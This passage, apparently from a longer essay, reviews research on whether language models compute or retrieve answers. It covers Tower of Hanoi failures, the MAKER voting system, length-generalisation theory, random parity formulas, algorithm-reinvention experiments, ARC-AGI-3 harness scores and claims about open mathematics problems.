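Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, avoided long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. The model still had great difficulty with about eight disks. Two copies working together struggled with as few as four and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that no model's output was cut short in tests with up to eight disks, so token limits are a poor explanation for failures at that size.

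Dellibarda Varela and colleagues got a very different result on the river puzzle. With a boat that holds four, Gemini reliably solved it for 100 pairs, which takes almost 200 crossings. One pair can bring the others across one pair at a time, so the same two crossings repeat until everyone is across. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat that holds three, where no such pattern works. So the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, and Gemini could repeat a simple procedure for a long time.

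The problem persisted in the next generation of models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on nine puzzles, and again reports a sharp collapse in performance on the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grows. GPT-5 Pro has a context window of 400,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview has one of about a million.

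Only part of Apple's argument still holds, which is that models could fail at a simple, explicit procedure long before they reached their output limit. This counts against the claim that they reliably carry out any procedure they can describe. It does not show that they only retrieve answers, because a system that computes can also make mistakes.

### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER makes a fresh call to a model for every move and includes only the information needed for that move, so the text of earlier moves can't interfere with the model's answer.

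MAKER also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer only when it is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the system completes the puzzle about a third of the time. With a lead of four votes, it succeeds about 99 percent of the time. The calculation assumes the votes are independent. To make shared errors less likely, MAKER discards answers with warning signs such as a wrong format.

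Relatively small models without long chains of thought were enough to produce the million correct moves. However, Meyerson and colleagues had already divided the task into single moves for them. The result also depends on an outer program that stores the position, counts the votes and starts the next call. Each call needs only a simple rule, which a small transition table could also supply. So these moves are evidence that the looped system computes reliably, but they are little evidence of how the model produces any one move.

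### Longer inputs than in training

Researchers who train their own models can set the exact length of the training examples. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), Xinting Huang and colleagues explain why transformers trained on short inputs sometimes answer correctly on long ones. They study transformers that learn a separate vector for each position. During training, short inputs start at different places in the context window, so that the model learns to use every position.

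The proof uses an idealised learner that picks a transformer from those that are right on inputs up to half the length of the window, choosing one that is nearly as simple as possible. If some transformer follows the correct rule at every length without becoming more complex as the window grows, then once the window is long enough, the learner's choice is also right on inputs that fill it. A transformer that treated long inputs differently would need extra complexity, so the learner would not pick it.

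The theory distinguishes tasks that look similar. A transformer can copy a text without repeated tokens, whatever its length, by looking up its last output token in the original text and writing the token that follows. If the text is ABAC, though, A is followed once by B and once by C, so the model also has to keep track of its place. In the experiments, transformers generalised to longer texts when copying without repeated tokens, but not when copying with them. They also failed to generalise on parity, although a suitable transformer can compute it in one pass.

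In practice, training may not find the simplest transformer that fits the data, and the theorem doesn't specify how long the window has to be. The theorem still helps in interpreting failures. A model that is right on short inputs and wrong on long ones may have learned a procedure that only works up to a certain length, rather than memorised the short answers one by one.

An external memory can help models solve longer problems than those they learned from. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) studies state-space models, which process text by updating a fixed-size state instead of using attention. With a memory tool, some of these models learned to solve logic problems on small networks of connected steps and then solved problems with 1,000 steps. They generalised less well on the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk doubles the number of moves.

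A memory outside the model also reduced errors in Qiao and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. GLM-4.5-Air made mathematical mistakes in 341 of the 1,300 problems when it had to solve each in one reply, but in only 126 with the loop. Of those 126, it chose the wrong next operation in 60 and got a calculation wrong in 66. However, with the loop, another 90 answers failed because they were too long or had the wrong format, compared with 11 without it. The experiment tested the model's reliability on long sums, but not strictly whether it could generalise to new lengths, because nobody outside the company knows the longest sums in its training data.

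### Random formulas

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) designed a task that rules out stored answers and many shortcuts. Each problem has a hidden list of terms. A term is true in an example if its switch is on and certain data bits are all 1. The example's label is 1 if an odd number of terms are true, and 0 otherwise.

The model receives the terms found so far and a set of labelled examples, and has to find the next term. If two of the known terms are true in an example whose label is 1, the next term must also be true, because the total has to be odd. After working this out for every example, the model can look for the data bits that determine when the next term is true. If there are 12 data bits and each term uses three of them, a guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

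The terms are random, so the training data almost certainly contain no copy of a given problem. The known terms give no clue to the next one, and the examples alone become less useful as the list grows, because the known terms obscure the next one's effect on the label. A model therefore has to combine the known terms with the examples, and a stored problem that looks similar does not help.

Without tools, accuracy on the next term collapsed as the number of known terms grew, though leading models stayed accurate with more terms than small ones did. Koplow and colleagues always supplied the correct earlier terms, so mistakes in previous steps can't have caused the collapse. It did not occur when the models could write and run code, so they evidently could describe the calculation but not carry it out reliably in text once it involved many terms. Their successes on shorter lists are better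 evidence against pure retrieval than a correct Tower of Hanoi program, because no textbook contains the answers for those lists.

### Algorithms that models had to rediscover

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models can find a known algorithm without remembering it. They took three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and trained them further until their answers no longer revealed a particular algorithm, because training a new model on data that never mention it would cost too much. They did this separately for 20 well-known algorithms. On average, 90 to 96 percent of the models' answers to test questions then revealed nothing about the target algorithm.

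The models then received programming problems that they could solve within the time limit only with an efficient method. They could run Python code, and after each failed attempt they got written feedback, which the same model generated. For each algorithm, the team ran 128 attempts without a hint, 128 with a general hint and 128 with a step-by-step explanation. These are some of the success rates for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, in percent:

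| Algorithm | What it does | No hint | General hint | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huffman | Gives short codes to common symbols | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Dijkstra | Finds shortest routes | 55.5 | 70.3 | 85.9 |
| Knuth–Morris–Pratt | Finds a word in a text | 0.0 | 15.6 | 56.2 |
| Moore vote | Finds an item that makes up over half of a list | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Strassen | Multiplies tables of numbers | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

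All three models failed every attempt without a hint on nine of the 20 algorithms. Before the extra training, the two models that write long chains of thought had solved problems for almost all of the 20. The Moore vote is striking because it needs only one stored item and a counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the stored one and down when it doesn't, and when it reaches zero, the next item replaces the stored one. Qwen could program this every time from an explanation but never found it on its own.

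The extra training may have removed too little or too much. Qwen still revealed something about Dijkstra's algorithm in 28 percent of test questions, so it may have remembered some of its solutions. The training also sometimes damaged other abilities. After Gemma-4-12B learned not to reveal the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs, its score on AIME problems fell from 82.2 to 53.3. This damage can't fully explain why the models failed to find the algorithm, because Qwen also failed and its score hardly changed. Still, because of it, Zhao and colleagues can't safely treat their success rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent.

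In a second experiment, the team left the weights unchanged and only prevented models from writing the algorithm's name. This lowered success rates by an average of 23.2 percentage points across four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The team thinks the name helps a model retrieve the method. These models still solved at least one problem for an average of 92.5 percent of the algorithms, compared with 98.8 percent when they could write the names.

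These results are good evidence that models rely on memory for algorithms they know, but weaker evidence that they can't work without memory, since finding a new algorithm is much harder than applying a general procedure. People had multiplied matrices for more than a century before Volker Strassen found his faster method in 1969. The three models in the main experiment are also small by the standards of 2026, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do better.

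### New games and open problems

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do and how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps some of the games private and scores models on them. When it released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 percent. The foundation reports two scores for a newer model, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

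The two scores come from the same model with different harnesses. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model, returns its moves to the game and controls what stays in the context window. The lower score comes from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models. The higher one comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the context. The difference in harness therefore accounts for 37 points. Neither score measures what GPT-6 Astra can do in a single pass. A player who had only memorised the public games would do badly on the hidden ones, but developers can train models on similar games, and general habits of exploration may carry over to the hidden games.

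Testing a model on open problems in mathematics does not completely rule out stored answers, since "open" can simply mean that nobody has noticed a published solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that lists these problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

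OpenAI has since claimed much stronger results, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Koplow and colleagues cite the claimed solution as a sign that reasoning models have some ability to solve problems unlike those in their training data. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

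A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims and that the result is new. If both hold, the model can't have retrieved the complete proof, though it may have retrieved many of the parts, as human mathematicians do when they use known theorems. Such a proof would refute the claim that the whole system only returns stored answers. But a long proof takes thousands of passes through the network, and any single pass might only recall a familiar step, just as someone multiplying long numbers on paper recalls that 7 × 8 is 56.
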